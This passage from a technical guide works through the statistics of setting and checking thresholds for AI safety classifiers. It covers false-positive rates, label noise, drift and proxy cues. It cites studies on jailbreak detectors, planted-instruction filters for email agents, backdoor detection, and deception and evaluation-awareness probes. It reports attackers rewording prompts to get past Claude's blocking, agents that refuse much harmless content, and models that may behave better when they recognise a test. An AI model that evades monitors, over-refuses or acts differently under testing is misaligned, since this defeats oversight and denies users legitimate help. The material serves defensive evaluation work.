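The comparison for Claude Sonnet 4 probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. At a true FPR of 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set would be falsely flagged, whereas a threshold that met the 1% target on that set could falsely flag at most 17. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sets may have differed, or the ordinary method may have set the threshold at a score that many emails shared and then flagged all of them. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold set at the right score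 would do exactly as well. The conformal method's advantage is that it can find that score before deployment.

The conformal threshold gave BERT a modest gain. With phishing and spam at 2% of emails, it cut false flags from 83 to 58 per 10,000 and raised the PPV from 71% to 78%. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the conformal threshold's error rates would give a PPV of about 1.6%.

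Bista and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate emails used to set BERT's threshold. With 100 emails, the FPR averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was just as large, so some thresholds missed the target. They recommend using at least 1,000, and scoring fresh legitimate examples to set a new threshold after any change to the model or its instructions. The guarantee fails if the traffic changes. BERT's FPR reached 2.1% when the legitimate test emails came from a different collection.

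### A bound that covers every threshold

The calculations so far concern one threshold. An operator may instead want to plot the FPR at every possible threshold and choose after seeing the curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound allows this. With n harmless examples, the chance that the measured FPR is off by more than ε at any threshold is at most 2 × e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

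For a margin of 0.1 percentage points (ε = 0.001), n is about 1.8 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which is far too wide for a classifier that needs an FPR below 0.1%.

The bound needs so many examples because it gives the same margin at every threshold. Measuring an FPR to within 0.1 points takes many more examples near 50% than near zero, and a safety classifier will never operate near 50%. If the operator lists 20 candidate thresholds in advance, it can divide the 5% risk of a wrong pass equally among them, allowing 0.25% for each. Any threshold with no false flags on 5,989 harmless examples then passes, so the operator can compare all 20 on the same set without a million examples.

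### When the reference labels are wrong

All these intervals are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Suppose people label the running example's million conversations, 100 of which are harmful. If they recognise 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they will mark 10,089 conversations as harmful, but only 90 of those are harmful.

The table shows how four classifiers would score against these labels. The second is the classifier from the running example, and its errors are independent of the labellers'.

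| Classifier | True PPV | Measured PPV | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of conversations at random | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Running example | 0.9% | 1.8% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Copies the labellers' decisions | 0.9% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The random classifier's measured PPV is a hundred times its true PPV, almost entirely because of the labellers' 1% error rate. The perfect classifier appears to miss over 99% of harmful conversations. The classifier that repeats the labellers' mistakes gets a perfect score. When the condition is rarer than the labelling errors, the test mostly measures agreement with those errors. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

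Rechecking the conversations that labellers marked as harmful can bring the measured PPV much closer to the true value. In the running example, labellers mark 181 of the 10,089 flagged conversations as harmful, 81 correctly and 100 wrongly. If other people with the same error rates recheck those 181, about 73 of the harmful ones and one of the harmless ones remain. The measured PPV falls from 1.8% to 0.7%, close to the true 0.9%. The recheck works only if the second group makes different mistakes. A language model asked twice may give the same answer both times.

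Language models now do much of the labelling, so it matters where each label came from. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system that classifies stored data by how much protection it needs. A field called "age" might hold a person's age or the length of time a computer may keep a temporary copy of a file. Language models suggest classifications, but people decide the reference labels, and Meta keeps the two separate. Otherwise, it could score a model against that model's own earlier suggestions. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

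### Running the classifier without acting

After a classifier passes its test, the operator can run it in shadow deployment, where it scores live requests and records what it would have flagged, but its mistakes don't affect users. This exposes the classifier to the real mix of harmless traffic, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the test set. Anthropic tested its weapons cascade this way before relying on it.

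A shadow run also measures the PPV directly. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of a million conversations, and reviewers read a random 200 of the flagged conversations and find that 36 are harmful. The estimated PPV is 18%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 24%. The reviewers should also read some unflagged conversations, mixed in with the others and unlabeled, because knowing that the classifier flagged a conversation may make them more inclined to judge it harmful.

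Shadow deployment can't show how people will respond once the classifier starts to act. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a test of Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation after answering. When the self-assessment was used to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what had triggered a block and keep rewording it. In a shadow run they would have had no reason to reword anything. An operator can study such reactions by first letting the classifier act on a small, random share of users.

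### Auditing after launch

Once the flags have consequences, regular random samples of flagged conversations show whether the PPV has fallen. Unflagged conversations must be sampled too, because the flagged ones don't include the harmful conversations the classifier missed. However, finding nothing harmful among 3,000 unflagged conversations shows only that the harmful share is below about 0.1%, which is ten times the base rate in the running example. A sample of that size would reveal a large failure but not a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 50%.

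Test requests known to be harmful can fill part of this gap. If an operator sends 50 through the live system each week and the classifier usually catches 45, catching only 20 in a week would be a clear warning. Daily tests on every platform would also show whether the classifier is running. During the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, there would have been no logged flags to audit, but one unblocked test request would have exposed the problem.

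### Self-assessment, one classifier scored against another

Validating a threshold depends heavily on the reference used to judge the flags, as Claude's self-assessment shows. Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate safety assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to 凤凰网. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the flags and harm categories and to bring Claude's priority scores closer to the stronger model's. The assessment adds less than 2% to the computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the assessment has run on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026, sending flags to offline review without blocking anything.

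Zhang and colleagues scored self-assessment against a stronger classifier, a language model working from written instructions, so the results for Claude Fable 5 (78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations) measure agreement with that classifier. The 94% doesn't show whether self-assessment itself rated those conversations high-priority. The 1% FPR most naturally means that self-assessment flagged 1% of the conversations that the stronger classifier did not flag. If those conversations were harder to classify than ordinary traffic, the FPR on live traffic would be lower.

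Taking the 78% and 1% at face value for live traffic gives these results per million conversations:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

A PPV of 0.8% would be far too low for automatic bans, but Anthropic uses the flags to decide where to look. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to the safety team. One such search found over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. At a 1% FPR, a customer with a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags, so a pattern of 100,000 violations can stand out even though a single flag is weak evidence.

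Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment still caught at least 80% of the fraud in the test. This is some evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misuse. The article also says that at a 1% false positive rate, sensitivity rose from about 16% in the smallest of four models to 96% in the largest. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, which suggests that the two figures come from different test sets or models and aren't directly comparable.

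Errors by the stronger classifier could make the 78% almost uninformative about real harm. Suppose that in a million conversations, it correctly flags 90 harmful ones and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless ones, an FPR of only 0.1%. Self-assessment also flags 78% of these 1,090 conversations and misses about 240. Those 240 could include all or none of the 90 harmful conversations, so self-assessment could catch anywhere from 0% to 100% of the 90. Human experts could narrow this range by reading a random sample of the conversations that both systems flagged and another of those that only one flagged.

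## Why does a validated threshold fail on new data?

A threshold can pass a careful test and still produce several times as many false flags as expected in use. The guarantees in the previous section all assume that new harmless items resemble those used to set and test the threshold. Chen and colleagues' limit on the false positive rate (FPR), for example, is guaranteed only if the safe examples used to set the threshold and later safe inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

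The operator may not notice that a classifier has become less accurate. The classifier produces no error message, and nobody labels live traffic as it arrives, as Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

### Three kinds of change

The base rate can change, for example during an attack campaign. This changes the positive predictive value (PPV) but not the sensitivity or the false positive rate (FPR).

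The mix of harmless traffic can also change, perhaps because a hospital starts using the service. The FPR is an average over all kinds of harmless conversation, so it can rise even though the classifier would still score each conversation the same.

Finally, the classifier or the model it monitors can change. The same request may then get a different score, so the old threshold no longer has the same effect.

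The table applies each change to the running example. In the third row, a new kind of conversation makes up 5% of harmless traffic, and the classifier flags 21% of these new conversations. In the last row, an update raises all the scores, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

| Change | Sensitivity | FPR | Flags per million | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
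| Base rate rises to 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| New kind of harmless traffic | 90% | 2% | 20,088 | 0.4% |
| Update raises all scores | 95% | 3% | 30,092 | 0.3% |

A threshold can fail on new data even when the classifier still separates good inputs from bad. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. The detector tracks how often the model accepts words that a smaller model has drafted for it, and an unusually low rate suggests a trigger. On clean inputs, the rate averaged about 0.83 for maths problems but 0.68 for summaries. A threshold of 0.75 might work well for maths but would flag most ordinary summaries. Inputs with a trigger averaged far below both, so each task had a suitable threshold.

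### Curated examples and real prompts

Developers often set thresholds on tidy public datasets because they are easy to obtain. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when real users' prompts replace those datasets. They tested five detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on four language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions.

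One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had a false positive rate above 5%. Setting the threshold on 200 real prompts instead of 200 Dolly prompts lowered the false positive rate, so the small sample was not the main problem.

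MTK also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so it gave other Dolly prompts especially low scores, and the threshold came out too low for prompts from other sources. On Llama 2, MTK's FPR on unseen Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%, so the threshold would have passed a test on new examples from the same source.

Tehabsim and colleagues then set MTK's threshold on real prompts, which brought its FPR down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than the 5% target allowed.

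### A text-similarity filter for email agents

An attacker can plant instructions in an email that spread to other AI agents if the agent reading it copies them into its reply. DonkeyRail, a public filter, checks for this by comparing each reply with the stored emails that the agent has read, and raises an alert if the wording overlaps too much. But people also ask agents to quote emails or reuse templates, which produces the same overlap.

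*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested the filter on harmless replies from two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were asked to acknowledge an email, quote it, paraphrase it or reuse it as a template. For each model, Xiao set a threshold on 192 replies, allowing at most three alerts, and the filter raised none. On 192 more replies from each model, to new requests with source emails in new formats, the filter flagged 15 of Luna's (7.81%) and 69 of Sol's (35.94%).

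By the 3/n rule, finding no alerts among 192 independent replies shows only that the FPR is below about 1.5%. At that rate, a new set of 192 would contain about three false alerts, and the chance of 15 or more would be less than one in a million.

The replies were not fully independent, though, because they came from 24 request templates, each combined with eight source emails. Counting each template as a single case raises the limit to about 12%. Chance can explain Luna's 7.81% only on this very cautious reading, and it can't explain Sol's 35.94% even then.

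Xiao could not determine whether the new requests or the new email formats caused the increase, because both changed at once. In an earlier run, the test reused the same request templates, and the filter raised no false alerts at its stricter threshold. This fits the idea that unfamiliar requests caused the increase, but that run differed in other ways too.

The model writing the replies also affected the FPR. At the filter's default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 36% of Luna's harmless replies and 51% of Sol's. Sol followed instructions better, copying the full text in 93 of the 96 quotation and template tasks, compared with 30 for Luna. The filter flagged every complete copy. An operator who upgraded from Luna to Sol would get better replies but also more false alerts, even if the filter stayed the same. Half of Xiao's tasks required copying, so the FPR for ordinary email would probably be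 much lower.

### Thresholds for images

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested threshold transfer on seven models that process both images and text. They instructed each model to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. The score was the model's probability of producing U as its first token, relative to S.

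This score depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. Weng and colleagues wrote 15 versions that all asked for the same judgement. For the same input, the scores from these versions had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. They then compared two ways of getting a single score:

- Use the one wording whose probabilities best fitted the labels in the training data. The measure of fit, called negative log-likelihood, heavily penalises confident mistakes.
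- Ask with all 15 wordings and average the scores.

They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on the training part of UnsafeBench, an image dataset, then applied them to new UnsafeBench images and to a different benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

| Scoring method | UnsafeBench: average FPR | UnsafeBench: range | HoliSafe-Bench: average FPR | HoliSafe-Bench: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting single wording | 5.4% | 4.1% to 7.4% | 17.4% | 0.4% to 52.1% |
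| Average of 15 wordings | 6.0% | 5.0% to 10.1% | 17.4% | 2.6% to 27.0% |

The thresholds mostly held on new images from the same benchmark but failed on images from the other benchmark. Averaging narrowed the range across models, but the average FPR was more than three times the target. With the wording that gave an FPR of 0.4%, the model also caught only 0.2% of the unsafe inputs, so that result isn't a success.

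Calibrating the scores made them work better as probabilities but did not fix the thresholds. The mean false positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 19.5% for a calibrated single wording and 17.4% for the calibrated average across wordings. Calibrating the average kept the inputs in the same order, so it did not change any of the 127,428 decisions that Weng and colleagues compared.

Moving from UnsafeBench to HoliSafe-Bench changed the classifier's instructions as well as the mix of harmless items. The instructions had to change because in UnsafeBench the classifier judges an image alone, while HoliSafe-Bench pairs each image with a question. Rewording alone can change the scores, so the new instructions may have caused some of the failure.

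### When a good average hides a bad rate

Suppose a classifier meets an FPR limit of 0.1% on a service where 95% of harmless conversations are in English and 5% are in Polish.

| Language | Harmless conversations | FPR | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950,000 | 0.05% | 475 |
| Polish | 50,000 | 1.05% | 525 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A harmless conversation in Polish is 21 times as likely to be flagged as one in English, and Polish speakers receive more than half of the false flags. If Polish grows to 20% of the traffic, the overall FPR rises to 0.25%, even though the FPR for each language is unchanged. The same can happen when more traffic comes from a particular profession, or from a coding tool that shares a threshold with a general chat app.

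Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured such differences for five open systems in eleven languages. Their harmless sentences deliberately resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. One classifier's typical score for these sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of the French sentences and 57.8% of the Portuguese ones. Ordinary messages would produce far fewer false flags, but the scores don't mean the same thing in both languages. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, though the study used public test sets and openly available models.

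A difference between groups can also come from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the wording was the same for each group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false flags on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Much of the original gap therefore came from how GLM handles reclaimed slurs. That helps a developer decide what to fix, but people who use those words in a friendly way would still get the extra flags.

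Small samples can also create gaps between languages' measured error rates. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and each has 100 test cases, the best and worst measured rates will differ by 9.2 points on average. With 400 cases per language, the expected gap is still 4.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose true error rate is 10 points higher, a test needs about 200 cases per language, and for a 5-point difference it needs about 800.

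### Separate thresholds and harder examples

An operator can set a separate threshold for each language, product or source of traffic. In the example, a higher threshold for Polish could bring its FPR down to 0.05%. But to show that a group's FPR is below even 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 harmless examples from that group without a false flag, or 33,000 for eleven languages. The operator also has to know which group a conversation belongs to. Software can usually detect the language, but it can't reliably detect whether a user is a virologist. An attacker might also switch to whichever language has the most lenient threshold.

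Raising a group's threshold also reduces that group's protection from harmful messages. If the classifier can't distinguish harmful from harmless messages in a language, no threshold will give that language both a low FPR and high sensitivity. Looking only at false positives can hide this problem. One small model tested by Sabadin and colleagues flagged 22.7% of the harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest rate of the eleven languages. It also missed 72.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi, the highest rate.

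Another option is to set one threshold on the hardest harmless examples available, so that the FPR on easier traffic stays below the limit. This also lowers sensitivity. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. Setting the threshold for one monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, on LMSYS-Chat instead of WildChat raised the number of requests that got past it from 162 to 270 out of 344.

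The hardest examples aren't always obvious, and they can differ between classifiers. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, contains simple safe requests and more elaborate ones written to be difficult. The false positive rate of gpt-oss-safeguard was 27% on the simple requests and 0% on the elaborate ones. For BabelGuard-7B, a model developed alongside the benchmark, the rates were 6% and 19% respectively. An operator therefore has to measure difficulty for its own classifier. Even then, later traffic may include harder examples than those it tested.

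### Reweighting old examples

If the mix of traffic has changed in a known way, the operator can reweight its old examples to match. Suppose Polish made up 5% of the harmless examples used to set the threshold but now makes up 20% of harmless traffic, and the rest is English. Each Polish example gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, and each English example gets 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The operator then raises the threshold until the weighted share of harmless examples flagged is back at 0.1%. Reweighting won't work if the old set has no Polish examples.

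Often nobody knows exactly what has changed. In that case, the operator can train a second program to tell old inputs from new ones, then give more weight to old examples that look new. Leong found that this failed for three of the four classifiers tested. The program separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing each input's representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights helped two of the classifiers on one kind of change, but Leong did not check whether it helped on other kinds.

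### Watching for drift

Counting flags is an easy way to notice a change. If the FPR in the running example doubles, daily flags rise from about 10,000 to 20,000, an increase far larger than the random variation of about 100. Reviewers still have to read a sample of the new flags to find the cause.

A stable flag count is much weaker evidence that the classifier still works. If the classifier in the running example stopped detecting harmful conversations altogether, flags would drop only from 10,089 to 9,999, a change that could easily seem to be due to chance.

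Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with older ones and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It detected 86.8% of the changes, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 inputs on average. But these were large changes, because the reference inputs were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The alarm also detects only a change in scores, which can happen without the classifier becoming less accurate. On mixed traffic, it produced 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong reset it on representative data.

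This kind of alarm is also poor at detecting changes among the few highest scores, which matter most for a strict threshold. Suppose the FPR rises from 0.1% to 1% and the other scores barely move. The largest gap between the distributions would be about 0.9 percentage points, but chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 points with 100 scores and 1.4 points with 10,000. The change would be much easier to see in the number of false flags, which would rise from about 10 to 100 over the same 10,000 harmless conversations.

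### Testing again after an update

An operator should validate the threshold again whenever the classifier, its instructions or the monitored model changes. Rescoring stored conversations is a quick way to check whether a new classifier gives different scores. It is less useful when the monitored model has changed, because the stored conversations contain the old model's answers. A test on Luna's replies, for example, would not have revealed how often the filter flags Sol's. In that case, the operator needs to collect answers from the new model and then run another shadow deployment.

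Some operators may not know that a model has been updated. Xiao accessed both models under names that did not identify a dated version, so a provider could replace the model behind such a name without the operator noticing. Sending the same harmless test requests every day can reveal a large change, but not a small rise in the FPR.

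## How can one tell that a classifier is firing on the wrong thing?

The email filter DonkeyRail is meant to catch planted instructions, but it measures copied wording, so in Xiao's tests it flagged agents that had quoted an email on request. Its designers chose that measure, but many classifiers learn a similar fault from their training data without anyone noticing. An unrelated cue is a feature other than the target condition that makes a classifier fire, such as a technical word. A proxy classifier is one whose score follows such a cue more than the target condition.

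### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 of each, and the word "toxin" appears in 950 of the harmful examples and 10 of the harmless ones. A rule that flags every example containing the word gets 1,940 of the 2,000 right, or 97%. Only the other 60 show that the word and the harm are different things, and intent is much harder to learn from 60 examples than a word is from 2,000. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available safety classifier, lists "chlorine gas", "malware" and "firearm" among the terms that can become such shortcuts.

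The way developers collect training examples can create a misleading cue. To train classifiers that judge a model's answers, they often take harmless answers from models that refuse dangerous requests and harmful answers from models without safety training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two widely used datasets of this kind. One contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". That label is correct for a plain refusal, but an answer can contain both refusal wording and dangerous content. In a classifier trained on this dataset, refusal wording changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful for 38% of the harmful answers in a test, while neutral sentences did so for under 1%.

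Feng and colleagues' cue lowers the score, so it causes misses. A cue that raises the score causes false flags, and it also causes misses when a harmful request lacks it. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports both errors in AI agents trained to resist planted instructions. The agents missed 73% to 86% of the attacks that avoided the learned cues, and they wrongly refused 25% to 71% of harmless content.

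### What a common cue does to PPV

Suppose a classifier responds to an innocent topic that makes up 2% of a million conversations.

| Conversations | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Harmless, on the innocent topic | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Harmless, everything else | 979,900 | 0.01% | 98 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 1,188 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is 90 / 1,188, or 7.6%. If the classifier had the same false positive rate (FPR) on the topic as on other traffic, the topic would produce 2 false flags instead of 1,000, and the PPV would be 47%. The overall FPR, only 0.11%, doesn't show that the topic makes up 2% of the traffic but produces 91% of the false flags. If the topic became twice as popular, the PPV would fall to about 4%.

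A high AUC does not rule out a proxy either. If all 100 harmful conversations concerned the topic, a program that flagged every conversation on it would catch them all, with an AUC of 0.99 but a PPV of only 0.5%.

### Six tests for a proxy

An operator who suspects a cue can proceed as follows.

1. Sort a sample of false flags by what seems to have caused them.
2. Run the classifier on harmless examples that contain the suspected cue.
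3. Build pairs of examples that differ in one respect, and compare their scores.
4. Measure the flag rate for all four combinations of condition and cue.
5. Check how well a word list or a topic label predicts the flags.
6. Alter the suspected feature inside the model, and see whether the score follows.

The first test suggests a cause, and the others check it in different ways.

### Sorting the false flags

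In a random sample of 200 false flags from the example, about 182 (91%) would concern the innocent topic. Reviewers should compare that figure with the topic's 2% share of harmless traffic. Without that comparison, a subject such as homework could look like a cause of false flags only because many people ask about it.

If the classifier scores every token, reviewers can also see where the score rises. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) used this method on linear probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some probes worked largely as keyword detectors, and most of the probes wrongly flagged people discussing strategy in a video game. The high scores fell on alarming words, even though the rest of the conversation made the context clear.

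The category a reviewer assigns to a flagged conversation is only a guess about what caused the flag. Conversations about virology tend to be long and technical, so the classifier could be responding to the topic, the length or the technical language. A high score at one word can also mislead, because the activations at that word carry information from the text before it. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations also learn nothing about the harmful ones that the classifier missed because they lacked the cue.

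### Harmless examples that contain the cue

A negative control is a test in which the correct result is no response. For a safety classifier, this means harmless text that contains the suspected cue. The XSTest dataset, for example, includes 250 harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests used to control for harmful vocabulary. Controls can also target more complicated conditions, such as deception. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for misbehaviour in AI models, tested published deception probes on honest texts that superficially resembled lies. The probes often fired on sarcasm and on recited text, where a false statement involves no intention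 to deceive.

Passing such a test shows only that a classifier doesn't fire on the cues in that test. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on five language models. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of the same XSTest requests, but they flagged 69% to 99% of a different set of harmless requests, each written to share its topic with a harmful one.

The flag rate on a negative control also differs from the FPR on live traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues make this point in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* about one of their own harmless test sets, which contains many requests that merely look dangerous. To estimate a cue's contribution to the live FPR, an operator can multiply the flag rate on the control by the share of harmless traffic that contains the cue. In the topic example, this gives 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. A cue that triggers a flag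 40% of the time but occurs in only 1 in 100,000 conversations would add four false flags per million conversations.

### Matched pairs

Schwarz's harmless requests came from matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. For instance, someone might ask for help deploying a piece of malware, or for help analysing it after an attack on their employer. If a classifier responds mainly to the topic, it will give both requests high scores.

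He trained each probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. He then set its threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests and used that same threshold in both tests below. The matched results come from his main set of 70 pairs.

| Test | AUC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 0.996 to 0.999 | 94% to 98% | 0% to 1.2% |
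| Matched pairs | 0.701 to 0.860 | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |

The probes did detect part of the difference between the two requests, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But the topic raised both scores so much that a harmless request from one pair often scored higher than a harmful request from another. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and applied them to the rest, the average of the miss rate and the FPR was still 23% to 33%. Three other kinds of probe wrongly flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

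Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz alone reviewed and labelled them. An automated judge's labels matched 94% of his, and removing the pairs where they differed hardly changed the AUC, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the results. Another 380 pairs, in three sets, gave broadly similar results. The main doubt is how well the pairs represent real traffic, where few harmless requests so closely resemble harmful ones.

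Wang and colleagues instead built their pairs by keeping the sentence and replacing the harmful part, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions from two of the datasets without changing their meaning, the share flagged fell from 63–79% to 0–17%. The probes had evidently learned the writing style of malicious test questions.

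Few pairs of texts differ in exactly one respect. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" removes both the danger and an alarming word, so a lower score could be due to either. A pair is more informative when the score stays the same, because then none of the changes had much effect on it.

Some probes transfer well to new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained simple probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where an error could seriously harm the user. On varied real-world datasets, their average AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models given the same task. But a probe that mainly detects topics can also have a high average AUC on varied conversations, and a conversation's topic is probably a better guide to whether it is high-stakes than to whether it is malicious.

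### Crossing the condition with the cue

A two-by-two test covers all four combinations of condition and cue. The invented example below shows the share of conversations flagged in each cell.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Target condition present | 95% | 40% |
| Target condition absent | 30% | 0.1% |

An ordinary test set may fall almost entirely in the top left and bottom right cells, because its harmful examples have the cue and its harmless ones lack it. On that test set, the classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of 95% and an FPR of 0.1%. The other two cells show that it flags 30% of harmless conversations that contain the cue and misses 60% of harmful conversations that lack it.

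The table also shows that the classifier responds to the condition, not just the cue. Among conversations with the cue, it flags 95% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones, whereas a pure cue detector would flag both at the same rate.

To learn how much the faults matter, the operator has to weight each cell by its share of live traffic. Suppose that a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and that the cue appears in 90 of those and in 20,000 of the harmless ones. The classifier then makes about 90 correct flags and 6,980 false ones, so its PPV is 1.3%. If it ignored the cue in harmless conversations, its PPV would be about 8%. Sensitivity also depends on the mix. It is 90% here, but would fall to 51% if attackers learned to avoid the cue and only 20 of the 100 harmful conversations contained it.

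Two hundred examples per cell are enough to measure the 40% rate to within about 7 percentage points. They are far too few for the bottom right cell, because finding no flags among 200 shows only that the rate is below about 1.5%. The operator can usually estimate that rate from ordinary traffic instead.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports such a check on a probe that classifies whether a language model is processing a test question or an ordinary user's request. Developers want to know this because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in real use. But test questions usually come in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, and the probe might be responding to the format. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite real users' requests in the same format. The table gives the share of prompts that the probe classified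 as tests.

| | Test format | Conversational format |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | 98.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary request | 94.5% | 0% |

The two rows are almost identical, so the probe detected the format and little else. Devbunova also checked whether length or tone could explain the result. The original test questions were longer than ordinary requests, so she chose training requests of matching length. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without the test format had almost no effect.

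Careless rewriting can hide a cue as well as create one. At first, the language model had filled in an answer in some of the rewritten requests, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests. Removing the answers raised this to 94–95%.

The study's evidence is weakest for conversational test questions. Devbunova used opening lines from a collection of dialogues used to test reasoning, which she calls an approximation. A single line of dialogue may not look like a test to anyone, so the 0% for these questions is weaker evidence than the 94.5% for reformatted requests. The study also covers only one language model.

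### Does a word list predict the flags?

A program that only counts words can't understand intent, so if it does about as well as the classifier on a test set, the test doesn't show that the classifier understands intent. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with such a program on test examples from the same datasets as the training examples. The probes were right more than 98% of the time, and the word counter was right at least 84% of the time and usually more than 95%.

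Two classifiers can reach the same answers using different features, so the comparison does not prove that the probes rely on words. In Schwarz's results, the word-based and letter-based programs had AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, close to those of his probes. On the matched pairs, the programs fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance, while the probes kept an AUC of at least 0.701. The probes had evidently learned something beyond vocabulary, but the broad test could hardly show it.

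A more direct check is to predict the classifier's own flags using only harmless examples, where every flag is an error. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) has suitable data from 2,390 legitimate requests made in a US competition where student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Most of the research team work for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. The refusals came from three language models released in 2024, not from a separate classifier, so the study shows what triggers a model's own refusals.

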